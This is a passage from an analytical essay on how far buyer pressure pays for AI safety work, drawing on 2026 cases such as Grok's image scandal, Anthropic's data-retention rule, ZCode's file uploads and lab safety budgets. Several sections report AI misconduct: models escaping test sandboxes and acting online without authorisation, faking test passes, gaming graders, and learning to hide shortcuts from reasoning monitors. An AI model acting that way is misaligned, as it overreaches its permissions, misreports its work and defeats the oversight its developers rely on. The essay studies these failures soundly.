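Wired reported that one large buyer, the General Services Administration, dropped a planned deal with xAI after the posts. But the GSA, which negotiates purchases for US government agencies, signed a deal in September that offered Grok for 42 cents per agency. The Pentagon announced a contract worth up to $200 million six days after the posts, although it had probably made most of the decision earlier. The measurable penalty was therefore a delay of about two months on a deal that brought in almost no money.

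A worse failure followed around the new year, when users of X used Grok to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. xAI first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. It imposed tighter limits after Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok and British and Californian authorities had opened investigations. While this was happening, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion from investors.

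This is a clear case of buyers failing to protect outsiders, since some of the buyers were putting those outsiders at risk.

### Models that reached outside systems

In 2026, labs' own disclosures also warned customers about safety failures. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic had removed the models' cyber safeguards for the tests, and a mistake in another company's test environment let the models reach the internet. The UK's AI Security Institute then reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests, for which it had given the model internet access.

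More disclosures followed in the autumn. 张 reports that Claude submitted several visa applications to the US State Department and a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police without anyone telling it to. OpenAI disclosed that agents in training had bypassed the barriers around their closed environment and that others had unexpectedly accessed government and university websites during tests. The company notified more than 100 organisations.

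Anthropic's revenue growth slowed but was still 45% over the third quarter, which included the first of these disclosures. A few cautious customers may have left, but the revenue figures rule out a mass departure.

Customers had several reasons to stay. The intrusions affected the outside organisations rather than the customers. Customers also use models with their safeguards switched on, so they could reasonably think the tests were a poor guide to their own risk. And a customer who left Anthropic for OpenAI would have found similar problems there.

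A stronger reaction from customers might have had a downside, because it would have given labs a reason to look less hard for faults or to keep quiet about them. Penalizing a lab for a candid red-team report would have the same effect.

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive said that going public in 2026 would be unwise because of concerns about AI safety. According to 张, the price of a contract that lets traders bet on OpenAI's valuation then fell by about 7% during the day. The traders may have been worried about the delay rather than about safety, so the fall doesn't measure what customers will pay for safety.

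### ZCode and a falling share price

The Chinese lab Zhipu is a more useful case because its shares trade in Hong Kong. On Friday 18 September 2026, users discovered that its programming tool ZCode could package the files they were working on and upload them to the company's servers. 张 reports that the function was on by default when it first appeared. Zhipu's shares fell by more than 16% over the next three trading days.

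The shares were already falling before the discovery, so the safety failure may not explain all of this drop. They lost 46% over September, or about 36% excluding the three days after the discovery. 每日经济新闻's *港股应用软件股持续大幅走低，智谱跌超12%，MiniMax跌超8%* (2026) reported a drop of over 12% on 8 September, before the uploads were known. The shares fell again on 14 September, when the company announced a plan to raise about $5 billion by selling shares and convertible bonds, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI’s Shares Sink on Plan to Raise USD5 Billion From Private Placement* (2026).

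Economists deal with this problem by estimating how a share would have moved anyway and subtracting that from its actual move. A rough version of this can use the rival Chinese lab MiniMax as the comparison. On 8 September, Zhipu fell by about 12% and MiniMax by about 8%, so Zhipu's drop was 1.5 times as large. On 23 September, 东方财富网's *港股大模型概念股持续走低，智谱跌超10%* (2026) reported that Zhipu fell by about 10% and MiniMax by about 5%. If the same ratio held, Zhipu would have fallen by 7.5% without any scandal, so ZCode and everything else specific to the company that day would explain about 2.5 percentage points.

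A ratio from one day's trading is very weak evidence, especially since all four figures are from partway through the day. But the calculation shows that an impressive number can easily become much smaller. Also, the share price measures what investors expected, and there are no figures for how many programmers stopped using the tool.

Zhipu's response is better evidence that the complaints mattered. By the following Monday, it had apologised and published ZCode's code for anyone to inspect, and it was planning controls that would let business customers stop it from keeping their data (TechNode, *Zhipu open-sources ZCode after data dispute and plans no-retention controls for MaaS*, 2026). Three days later, it said it had finished a security overhaul and removed the ways of uploading users' projects (TechNode, *Zhipu says ZCode removed repository-upload paths after data controversy*, 2026).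 The fault harmed the customers themselves, who could find it by watching what the software sent and could switch to other programming tools.

### What airlines lose after a crash

Airlines offer much better data, because fatal crashes are dated and impossible to hide. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, studied accidents at US airlines between 1960 and 1985. An airline's shares lost about 1% of their value on average after a fatal accident. Passengers hardly reacted before the government deregulated fares and routes in 1978. They seemed to react more afterwards, but the evidence was weak.

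For an airline worth $10 billion, a 1% fall in value is $100 million. If a crash kills 150 people and society values each life at $10 million, the deaths alone cost $1.5 billion, or 15 times as much.

Investors consider whether an airline was to blame for a crash. In *Crisis in the Cockpit?* (1989), Mitchell and Maloney found that an airline's shares fell by about 2% after crashes that were its fault, with no clear effect after other crashes. They attributed roughly two fifths of the loss to higher insurance premiums, so the 2% fall overstates how much the airline lost through its reputation with passengers.

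So customers may punish a firm only mildly even when everybody knows about the failure. In the reputation model, the chance of getting caught is then close to one, but few customers leave. One explanation is that passengers believe, perhaps correctly, that every airline is safe because regulators set the standards. If so, they might be less forgiving in an unregulated market.

The comparison with airlines is still discouraging for AI. Official investigators publish the cause of a crash, and this information about fault made the difference between a 2% loss and none. AI customers usually have to rely on the lab's own account of a failure. They also have less reason than airline passengers to believe that a regulator has already dealt with the problem.

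### Fable 5 and the 30-day rule

Customers reacted much more strongly to one lab's safeguard than to most of these failures. Many businesses had zero-data-retention agreements with Anthropic, under which the lab kept no copy of their prompts and outputs. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began keeping this data for 30 days for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most capable models at the time. The rule applied on every platform that offered them, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*. It overrode existing zero-retention agreements, as Forrester warned buyers in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. Consumers saw no change, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

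Anthropic wanted to catch attacks that it couldn't detect from any single request. An attacker might send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. Someone planning a break-in might ask about a company's software one day and its security tools the next. A lab that deletes each request after checking it can't connect related requests.

Anthropic tried to reassure customers about the confidentiality of their data. It said that its staff could read a conversation only if automated systems flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer asked them to. A log that the reviewers couldn't alter would record every reading. Anthropic also promised not to train its models on the data.

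This didn't satisfy every customer. Two days after the rule took effect, TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* (2026) reported that Microsoft had limited its own employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the rule. Anthropic later conceded that many customers, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models that kept their data. A bank that lets another company hold sensitive data may have to tell all its clients, change its contracts and arrange new audits. Law firms and drug companies have rules about who may see certain documents, and those rules don't allow Anthropic reviewers to see them.

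In its August risk report, Anthropic called the rule essential but predicted that it would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026).

It is unclear how much the rule reduced business. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi, 2026) mentions that relatively few customers adopted Fable 5. But the model's high price, or a US government order that temporarily cut off access to it in June, could also have put customers off.

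The competitors did not follow. On 19 August, OpenAI previewed a system called Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns of misuse across related conversations but sends OpenAI only a narrow warning signal. Customers can keep the data on their own infrastructure or hold the encryption keys. The next day, Reuters reported that Anthropic was planning something similar. Its source said the change had been in development for months, so OpenAI's preview probably didn't cause it, though it may have affected the timing.

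### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic announced its alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September. The company had worked on it with more than 100 customers, including a group representing the security chiefs of the largest US banks. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, told CNBC that the work had taken hundreds of hours, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

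Under the new design, prompts and outputs stay for 30 days in the customer's own cloud account, where automated systems search them for signs of serious misuse. Any warning goes to the customer's security team. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the main features as options that each customer can switch on. Anthropic doesn't charge for the service, but customers who store their own data pay their cloud provider for storage.

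The system wasn't ready in September, so Anthropic gave eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in the meantime. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the 30-day rule still applied to organisations that had zero-retention agreements but hadn't heard from Anthropic that they were eligible.

Anthropic began rolling out Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 23 November, according to *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (Europa Press, 2026). Two days later, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) described it as a public beta, available directly from Anthropic and through Amazon's and Google's clouds, with Microsoft's to follow. The system writes up each suspected threat as a "Safety Case" that contains none of the customer's prompts or outputs,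 and the customer's staff can then investigate the threat.

The table compares the four arrangements for a business that wanted zero retention.

| | Before June | 30-day rule | Interim terms from September | New system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the data | Nobody | Anthropic or a cloud provider | Nobody | The customer, in its own cloud account |
| Can automated checks connect separate requests? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
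| Who investigates a warning | Does not apply | Approved Anthropic staff | Does not apply | The customer's staff |

### A weaker safeguard or a better one?

One reading is that buyers weakened a safeguard that protected other people. The best evidence is the interim terms, under which Anthropic went back to checking each request separately for eligible customers, after arguing that this was not enough for models this capable. This lasted almost 12 weeks, and longer for customers still waiting at the end of November. If Anthropic's original argument was right, other people were less safe during that time.

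The new system also lets the customer, rather than the lab, decide what to do with a warning. If an employee uses the model to break into another company, the employer's security team will probably want to stop it. But if management ordered the break-in, the warning goes to the people least likely to act on it. Attacks spread across several customers' accounts could be another weak spot. Anthropic describes connecting activity across sessions and accounts, but doesn't explain how it would connect warnings from two companies that each hold their own data.

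The other reading is that the customers and the lab found a better design. Compared with the arrangements before June, the new system adds checks across many requests and gives up very little privacy. It also helps customers protect themselves, because attackers sometimes use a company's account with stolen passwords, and the company wants to know about this as much as the eventual victim does. The company's security staff may also judge a warning better than an outsider would, since they know which employees are supposed to be testing for weaknesses.

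A stricter safeguard can also protect fewer people if customers refuse it. Suppose 1,000 companies want a model like Fable 5, and attackers are equally likely to misuse any company's account. 600 companies accept the 30-day rule, and Anthropic stops 90% of the attacks that run through their accounts. The other 400 go to a rival that checks each request only in isolation and stops no attacks, so 54% of all attacks are prevented.

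If 950 companies accept the new system, it has to stop only 57% of the attacks on their accounts to do as well. If it stops 75%, it prevents 71% of attacks overall. But the result depends on what the other companies would have used instead. If they had stayed with an older model that was much less useful to attackers, their refusal would have done less harm.

The second reading seems more convincing for banks and other established companies. They are more likely to have an account stolen than to organise an attack, so their interests mostly match those of outsiders. That reading is much less convincing for a customer that wants to do harm, and the outcome then depends on how carefully Anthropic decides who is eligible. The 12-week gap is hard to defend on safety grounds in either case. Anthropic could have kept the old rule until the replacement was ready, though it would presumably have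 lost business.

### The Pentagon objects to Anthropic's limits

A safeguard can also restrict how customers use a model. Anthropic refused to allow the US military unrestricted lawful use of its models, because this could include mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The Pentagon also labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which Fortune (2026) says limited the use of its products by defence contractors as well as military agencies.

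Most buyers have less power over a lab than this case suggests. An ordinary customer that dislikes a lab's terms can only leave, but the Pentagon could also discourage other companies from buying. Anthropic challenged the label in court. A district court largely agreed with the company in August and found that the government had retaliated against it, but a divided appeals court panel upheld the label in September. Nolan reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company also warned investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases, buy elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts.

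OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the February order. It said the agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but many people doubted the wording was strong enough.

Consumers reacted in the opposite way from the government. On 28 February, people in the US removed the ChatGPT app nearly four times as often as the day before, according to figures from the research firm Sensor Tower reported by TechCrunch. Downloads of Claude rose by 51% the same day, and it became the most popular free app in Apple's US store. A few days later, OpenAI changed its agreement to state the limit on domestic surveillance more explicitly. Its chief executive admitted that the original announcement had looked opportunistic.

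This is probably the best evidence in these cases that customers reward a lab for protecting other people. The effect was fast, and it was large enough to worry OpenAI. Switching took customers little effort, since deleting one free app and downloading another takes a minute. OpenAI's growth soon resumed or never stopped, with weekly ChatGPT users rising from about 900 million in late February to about 1.2 billion by the autumn.

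The consumers also gave nothing up, because the limits applied to the military's use of Claude, including for autonomous weapons.

### Protecting the customer and watching the customer

Customers' reactions are easier to understand if we sort safeguards by whom they protect and whom they inconvenience. ZCode's users wanted protection against the seller, Zhipu, which provided it within a week. Anthropic's business customers objected to a safeguard that monitored them, partly to protect other people, until Anthropic changed it.

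| Safeguard | Does it protect the buyer? | Does it restrict or watch the buyer? | Likely reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a tool from uploading the buyer's files | Yes | No | Buyers insist on it |
| Warning the buyer about stolen passwords | Yes | Slightly | Buyers accept it if they control the data |
| Making a chatbot flatter people less | Yes, but they may not notice | No, though they may enjoy it less | Mixed |
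| Letting the lab read suspicious conversations | Slightly | Yes | Many businesses resist |
| Refusing dangerous requests | Rarely | Yes | Those who run into it complain |
| Ruling out surveillance and autonomous weapons | No | Yes, if the buyer wants them | That buyer resists, while others may approve |

Refusals can annoy customers who mean no harm. Fable 5 can block questions about hacking, biology and chemistry and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says this happens in under 5% of sessions, according to Forrester. A company with 10,000 sessions a day could still have several hundred of them interrupted. A firm that tests its clients' computer security would be interrupted far more often, so it has a good reason to look for a lab with looser rules.

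Even customers who accept a safeguard have reason to object if the lab hides when it is active. Fortune reports that Anthropic's initial decision to obscure when Fable 5's safeguards were at work upset AI researchers. A researcher who gets a poor answer needs to know whether the model couldn't do better or a safeguard interfered, so hiding the safeguard makes the product's quality harder to judge.

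The Fable 5 case also suggests that a lab can sometimes redesign a safeguard to make it more appealing to customers. The monitoring still looks for the same kinds of attack, but the customer now holds the data and gets the warnings. Wells Fargo's security chief, Munish Kumar Sharma, said the bank helped to shape the safeguards "because our industry needs them", in a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Such support is unusual for a system that monitors the customer's own staff. A redesign seems less likely to make a fraudster welcome a fraud filter, or to persuade a government that wants to use a model for surveillance to pay extra for one that refuses.

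## How much alignment work does buyer pressure pay for?

A bank will help design a safeguard that warns it about stolen passwords, because the safeguard protects the bank. Much alignment work appeals to customers because it benefits them too. A model that doesn't follow instructions, makes up facts or falsely reports that it has finished a job is a worse product, so a lab that fixes these faults can expect to earn some money from doing so. Buyers might therefore fund a good deal of alignment work.

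### Alignment as a product feature

Suppose a programmer asks a model to fix a bug that makes a project's automatic tests fail. If the model can't find the bug, it may rewrite the tests so that they pass, then report success. Safety researchers call it reward hacking when a model exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wanted. The programmer just wants the bug fixed, but the researchers also worry that a more capable model will cheat in the same way when more is at stake.

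An example with invented numbers shows how much that wish could be worth. A software company gives a model 5,000 such tasks a month, and the model fakes a pass on 100 of them. The company's engineers catch 80 of the fakes and spend $400 repairing each one, which comes to $384,000 a year. A model that cheated half as often would save the company $192,000 a year. If the lab has 500 customers like this and can capture half of what they save, it can profitably spend up to $48 million a year to halve the cheating.

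Many of the faults that worry safety researchers also cost customers money. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten widely studied faults that a model in real use could plausibly show. A business would want most of them fixed for its own sake, including reward hacking, hallucination, leaking private information and obeying instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document. Compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards), by contrast, mostly harms outsiders. Power seeking can also cost a business money, for example when an agent starts jobs nobody asked for on its employer's computers.

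Buyers can also pay for part of a project that they wouldn't fund alone. Suppose a method for reading a model's internal workings costs $20 million to develop. It would help the lab detect hidden goals, and also find ordinary faults whose repair would bring in $15 million in extra sales. The lab would go ahead if it valued detecting hidden goals at only $5 million. Without the extra sales, it would have to value this at the full $20 million. Demand for a better product therefore makes other safety work cheaper for a lab that places some value on it.

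### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic protects its safety decisions from shareholders, which it would have little reason to do if it expected buyers to pay for all the safety it wanted. On the cover of its October prospectus, it calls its legal form, a public benefit corporation, "consistent with our commitment to artificial intelligence (“AI”) safety and responsibility". An independent trust, whose members have no financial stake, can generally elect a majority of the board. The seven co-founders will control a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Neither the trust's shares nor the founders' share pays anything, so ordinary shareholders have a claim on the profits but limited influence over how the company makes them.

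This is weak evidence that the founders expect safety and profit to conflict at some point, because founders of many technology companies keep control for ordinary reasons. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

Anthropic's pitch to investors is more conventional than its structure. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as treating most alignment problems as everyday ones and playing down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic wants credit for a grand mission while sounding like as normal a company as possible. A company selling shares has a reason to stress the kinds of safety that help sales. But the prospectus also discusses the dispute over data retention, in which a safeguard put off some customers.

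Labs' advertising is some evidence that alignment sells. OpenAI used the word "aligned" in the first line of its GPT-6 Astra launch post and reported a steep fall in how often the model exceeded its authority. A critic might reply that labs are selling only the appearance of alignment. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, has spoken of a "veneer of safety" that Anthropic used to market itself (AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*). But even the appearance of safety would help a lab's marketing only if it appealed to some buyers.

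Khlaaf also complains that Anthropic has concentrated too much on possible catastrophes and too little on present harm, such as a chatbot's ordinary errors. Buyer demand should produce the opposite imbalance, so if she is right, something other than buyers has been setting many of Anthropic's priorities.

### When a fault becomes harder to see

The software company in the example caught 80 of its 100 faked passes, so it would pay to get rid of those 80. It has no way to reward a lab for removing the other 20. It also can't easily tell a model that cheats less from one that hides its cheating better.

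| | Faked passes per month | Fakes the engineers catch | Fakes they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Model A, which cheats half as often | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Model B, which cheats as often but hides it better | 100 | 20 | 80 |

Model B has quadrupled the number of fakes that get into finished software, but it looks like the bigger improvement to the company because the engineers catch 75% fewer of them.

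Google has reported a case in which training made a fault harder to see. Models often write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read this text for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning too. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, which would have looked like success to anyone who only read the reasoning. But the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them, which a monitor relying on the reasoning would have missed, rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

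Customers did not cause the accident, but a lab could create the same pressure on purpose by training a model until complaints stop. An OpenAI update made its model flatter users, partly because it was trained on their ratings. Similarly, a model trained on complaints about cheating gets the same reward for hiding its cheating as for working honestly.

Google cites the episode to explain why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. That policy preserves a useful warning sign, though the reasoning may look bad for the lab if anyone publishes it. Google also tested whether Gemini 4 Argon would sabotage safety monitoring when tempted. The model didn't, but in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. A lab that only wanted fewer complaints would have little reason to run the sabotage test or to publish the failed penalty.

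### Cheaper fixes for measurable faults

Labs can improve fastest on faults they can score automatically, and AI is beginning to do this work. Chen and colleagues used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 as alignment researchers. For each of the ten failures, five agents read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. Each attempt got about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result on several benchmarks, and the agents could study one another's scores before trying again.

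The agents reduced all ten failures without much loss of general ability. For each failure, their top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, none of which became a reported result. In most of these, the agents resubmitted the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

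Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the failures and gave them up to eight hours each. The agents' best method overtook the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. A researcher cost $150 an hour, so one idea cost up to $1,200. Five agents at $4 an hour each would overtake the best idea for about $130, not counting the cost of the chips.

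Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. Only the agents could revise their methods after seeing the scores. Their best result was also the highest of roughly 150, so it includes some luck. But a lab choosing between agents and researchers would care less about whether the contest was fair than about which gives it a better model for the money.

An early trial on a commercial model also went well. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an unfinished version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. Chen and colleagues warn that this result covers only those ten failures, not alignment in general.

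Progress looks much slower on tasks for which nobody can write a benchmark. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell good ideas for safety research from bad ones. They had experienced safety researchers score proposals, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores, then kept 92 pairs in which one proposal was clearly better. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree on 77%.

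With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so Fable 5 may have done little better than guessing. It did better on 74 pairs of proposals that answered different research questions, scoring 69%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. Baig and colleagues think future models could match human researchers.

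Before the discussions, the human researchers agreed with one another in their scores only 53% of the time. If specialists struggle to agree on which safety research is promising, a purchasing manager is unlikely to be able to reward the lab that does the better research.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2026) warns that if labs automate this kind of work anyway, AI systems could produce compelling results that contain serious errors, even without trying to deceive anyone. If neither people nor other AI systems noticed the errors, the lab would be mistakenly confident that its next model was safe, and would tell customers it was.

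These results suggest that measurable fixes are getting cheaper faster than the rest of alignment. This is an inference, because neither experiment tracked costs over time, and proposing a training method is a different task from judging a research proposal. Cheaper fixes could also help the harder work by freeing human researchers for it. But a lab that invests only in what its customers will pay for has no reason to move them there. It could just as well keep the savings or have those researchers make the model more capable.

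### Models that no customer uses

Buyers can refuse a released model, but they have no say over one that a lab uses only for its own work. Such use is growing quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company handing a growing share of AI development to its own systems. By August 2026, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). This figure is rough because Anthropic got it by having Claude study a sample of internal tasks and a separate Claude model judge how much of each the AI did.

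In a sense these models do have a customer, the lab itself, which is unusually well informed. It has full logs, can inspect a model's internal workings and can retrain the model. If Claude fakes the result of an experiment, Anthropic wastes time and computing power, so it has a strong commercial reason to prevent that. A lab has less commercial reason to prevent harm to others. In July 2026, OpenAI models that the company was testing for hacking skills escaped their closed environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). A model that helps train its successor could also pass on a flaw long before any outside customer sees the result.

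Labs pay contractors to chat with their models and rate the answers. Anthropic's customers weren't going to catch safety problems on the platforms used for this work, since the platforms weren't part of the product they bought. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February, had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic later raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed at that time from very low to low. A few contractors also exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable, and the flaw stayed open for several weeks.

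Anthropic spends money on monitoring its own agents. One system checks what they are about to do and can block it. In August it checked over a billion decisions and blocked more than 21,000 of them, about one in 47,000. Another system reviews finished work. Each week it flags about 100,000 transcripts for a closer look, and people read the 50 or so with the highest priority. No buyer ordered this monitoring, although it protects Anthropic's own systems as well as everyone else.

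### Faults that don't exist yet

Work on future systems also has no paying customer. A company that buys Claude today gains nothing yet from research on the models of 2029, and it can wait until those models are out to see which lab's are safest.

The wait before future models go on sale can't fully explain any shortfall in alignment research, because capability research involves the same wait. Labs spend billions on models that nobody can buy yet because they expect customers to recognise a more capable model and pay for it. Alignment research on future models is also a good commercial bet if customers will recognise better alignment and pay for it. If companies won't let an agent run their payroll until they have grounds to trust it, a lab that can supply those grounds will win their business. But if a successful pilot is enough to persuade them, the research earns much less, and rivals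 may copy whatever the lab publishes.

Chen and colleagues list further reasons why progress on the future problems may lag. Some faults have no benchmark because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. Others may appear only when an agent works for days, which makes each experiment slow and expensive. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

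Long-range work also competes for staff with work that produces results sooner, even at a lab that wants both. In May 2026, Anthropic postponed the target date for the first phase of its "moonshot" research projects from 15 May to 30 September to concentrate on a nearer goal. It judged that the nearer goal offered greater safety benefits, and it had come to doubt that isolated networks, one of the ideas under study, would be practical in the next year or two. Anthropic didn't cite customers, and its choice may have been right. But when a project has no customers, nobody outside the lab complains if it is delayed.

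### What labs spend

Labs publish very little about their safety budgets. The clearest figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026. IT之家 reports that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July went to safety research. The share was about 12% for the research and development that AI itself carried out.

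Anthropic considers these figures conservative. They leave out work that improves both safety and capability, which is the work buyers are most likely to fund. They also leave out the computing power used by the classifiers that check customers' requests. Safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model, so a lab could have a fifth of its researchers on safety and still report using a single-digit percentage of its computing power for it. The figures also cover only one week in July, which may not be typical.

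Anthropic counted computing power instead of money or people because it considers computing power "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. That would make the measure useful in any agreement to slow AI development (Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

The research group Epoch AI has broken down Anthropic's spending using figures from The Information, a technology news site. The figures suggest total expenses of about $9.7 billion for 2025, including $4.1 billion for training models. The breakdown covers computing, staff and other costs but doesn't list safety separately. If 6% of the $4.1 billion had gone to safety research, that would have been about $250 million, roughly a thousandth of the $310 billion a year that Jones would have the US spend. This estimate mixes two years and ignores salaries, so it gives only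 the order of magnitude.

The nearest figure from another lab measures spending on supervision rather than research. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and introduced a new monitoring system for its riskiest work. According to Constantin, the system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Because that percentage applies only to the covered work, it doesn't show that OpenAI is three times as careful as Anthropic. If the system covered a quarter of OpenAI's research computing, monitoring would take up slightly less than 5% of the total.

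Another approach is to count publications. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* used a language model to classify the titles of labs' research as safety, capability or something else, then estimated how each company's safety share changed over time. According to the analysis, readers shouldn't make much of the gap between Google DeepMind and the other two labs, because a paper in an index isn't the same as a post on a company's front page. Publication counts also miss secret research, and labs have a commercial reason to keep capability research secret, so the counts may overstate the labs' focus on safety.

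More safety research would take computing power from other uses. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its chips among customers, capability research and safety research. A regulator tries to make a catastrophe less likely while limiting how much service customers lose and how long new capabilities are delayed. In the model, moving chips from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers the probability of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%. Also cutting capability research lowers it by at most about one more percentage point under the rules Gan tested.

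These percentages depend on Gan's assumptions about how well safety research works, which nobody has measured. The conflict of interest is easier to believe, because every chip moved from customers to safety research makes their service a bit slower or more expensive, while everyone shares the protection. In Gan's model, a regulator decides how many chips go to safety research. If customers decided, many would move to a lab that kept more of its chips for them.

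### Several motives for one budget

Even if we knew exactly how much a lab spends on safety, we wouldn't know how much of that spending buyers caused. Suppose customer demand would justify $100 million of alignment work, the law requires $80 million, and the founders would insist on $120 million regardless. If these are largely the same projects, the lab spends $120 million. It can truthfully say that customers value the work and that the law requires much of it, but its budget wouldn't change if customers stopped caring.

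Real labs have all of these motives. Anthropic notes in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* that several recent state laws require AI companies to describe their safety practices publicly. The company supported these laws but now thinks transparency is no longer enough. A lab that neglects safety may also lose researchers who care about it to a rival. Some lab documents cover dangers that few customers would ask about. For example, about ten pages of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) deal with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, which a travel agency wouldn't need to read about to choose a chatbot.

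A lab can also use investors' money to pay for research that no current customer wants. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. A lab with that much money can fund such research for as long as whoever controls it wishes. The investors presumably expect customers to repay them eventually, but until then the lab has a lot of freedom.

The motives are hard to separate in the case of OpenAI's monitoring system. The company said it wouldn't bill customers for the extra 20%. Perhaps it thought they wouldn't pay for monitoring that mainly protects other people. It may also have feared losing them to a cheaper rival, or have decided that another breach would hurt it more, through lawsuits, regulation and lost trust, than paying for the monitoring.

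A case where one motive changes and the others stay the same would be more informative, and Anthropic's share offering may come close. It will add shareholders who want profits, while the company's customers and legal obligations stay much the same. If Anthropic then spends less on research into hidden goals and future systems but continues its work on faked test passes, buyers were probably paying only for the work on faked passes. The founders' 50.1% of the votes may prevent a proper test, because it lets them outvote the new shareholders.

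## Can audits, warranties and insurance let buyers pay for safety?

A customer who can't see a fault may be able to rely on someone who can, or on a promise that the seller will pay if the fault turns up. Sellers in other markets publish proof of their quality, guarantee their products, submit to inspections and buy insurance that costs careless firms more. If these measures worked for frontier AI, customers could pay a lab for safety they can't check themselves.

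### When silence is bad news

Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, argued separately in 1981 that sellers will reveal their quality without anyone forcing them to. Suppose four labs have models worth $100, $80, $60 and $40 to a customer, and each lab can prove what its model is worth. If all four keep quiet, customers pay the average, $70, so the two best labs gain by publishing their proof. Customers then know that a silent lab's model is worth $60 or $40 and pay $50 for it, so the $60 lab publishes too. Only the worst lab gains nothing by publishing, and customers correctly infer from its silence that its model is worth $40.

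The table shows what happens when publishing is expensive, or when half the labs at each quality level never ran the test that would give them proof.

| | Who publishes | What customers pay a silent lab |
|---|---|---|
| Every lab has proof, and publishing is free | All but the worst | $40 |
| Publishing costs a lab $15 per customer | The $100 and $80 labs | $50 |
| Half the labs have no proof, and publishing is free | The $100 and $80 labs that have proof | About $63 |

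In the last row, a lab that tested its model and found it was worth $60 doesn't disclose the result, and customers can't tell it apart from the labs that never tested.

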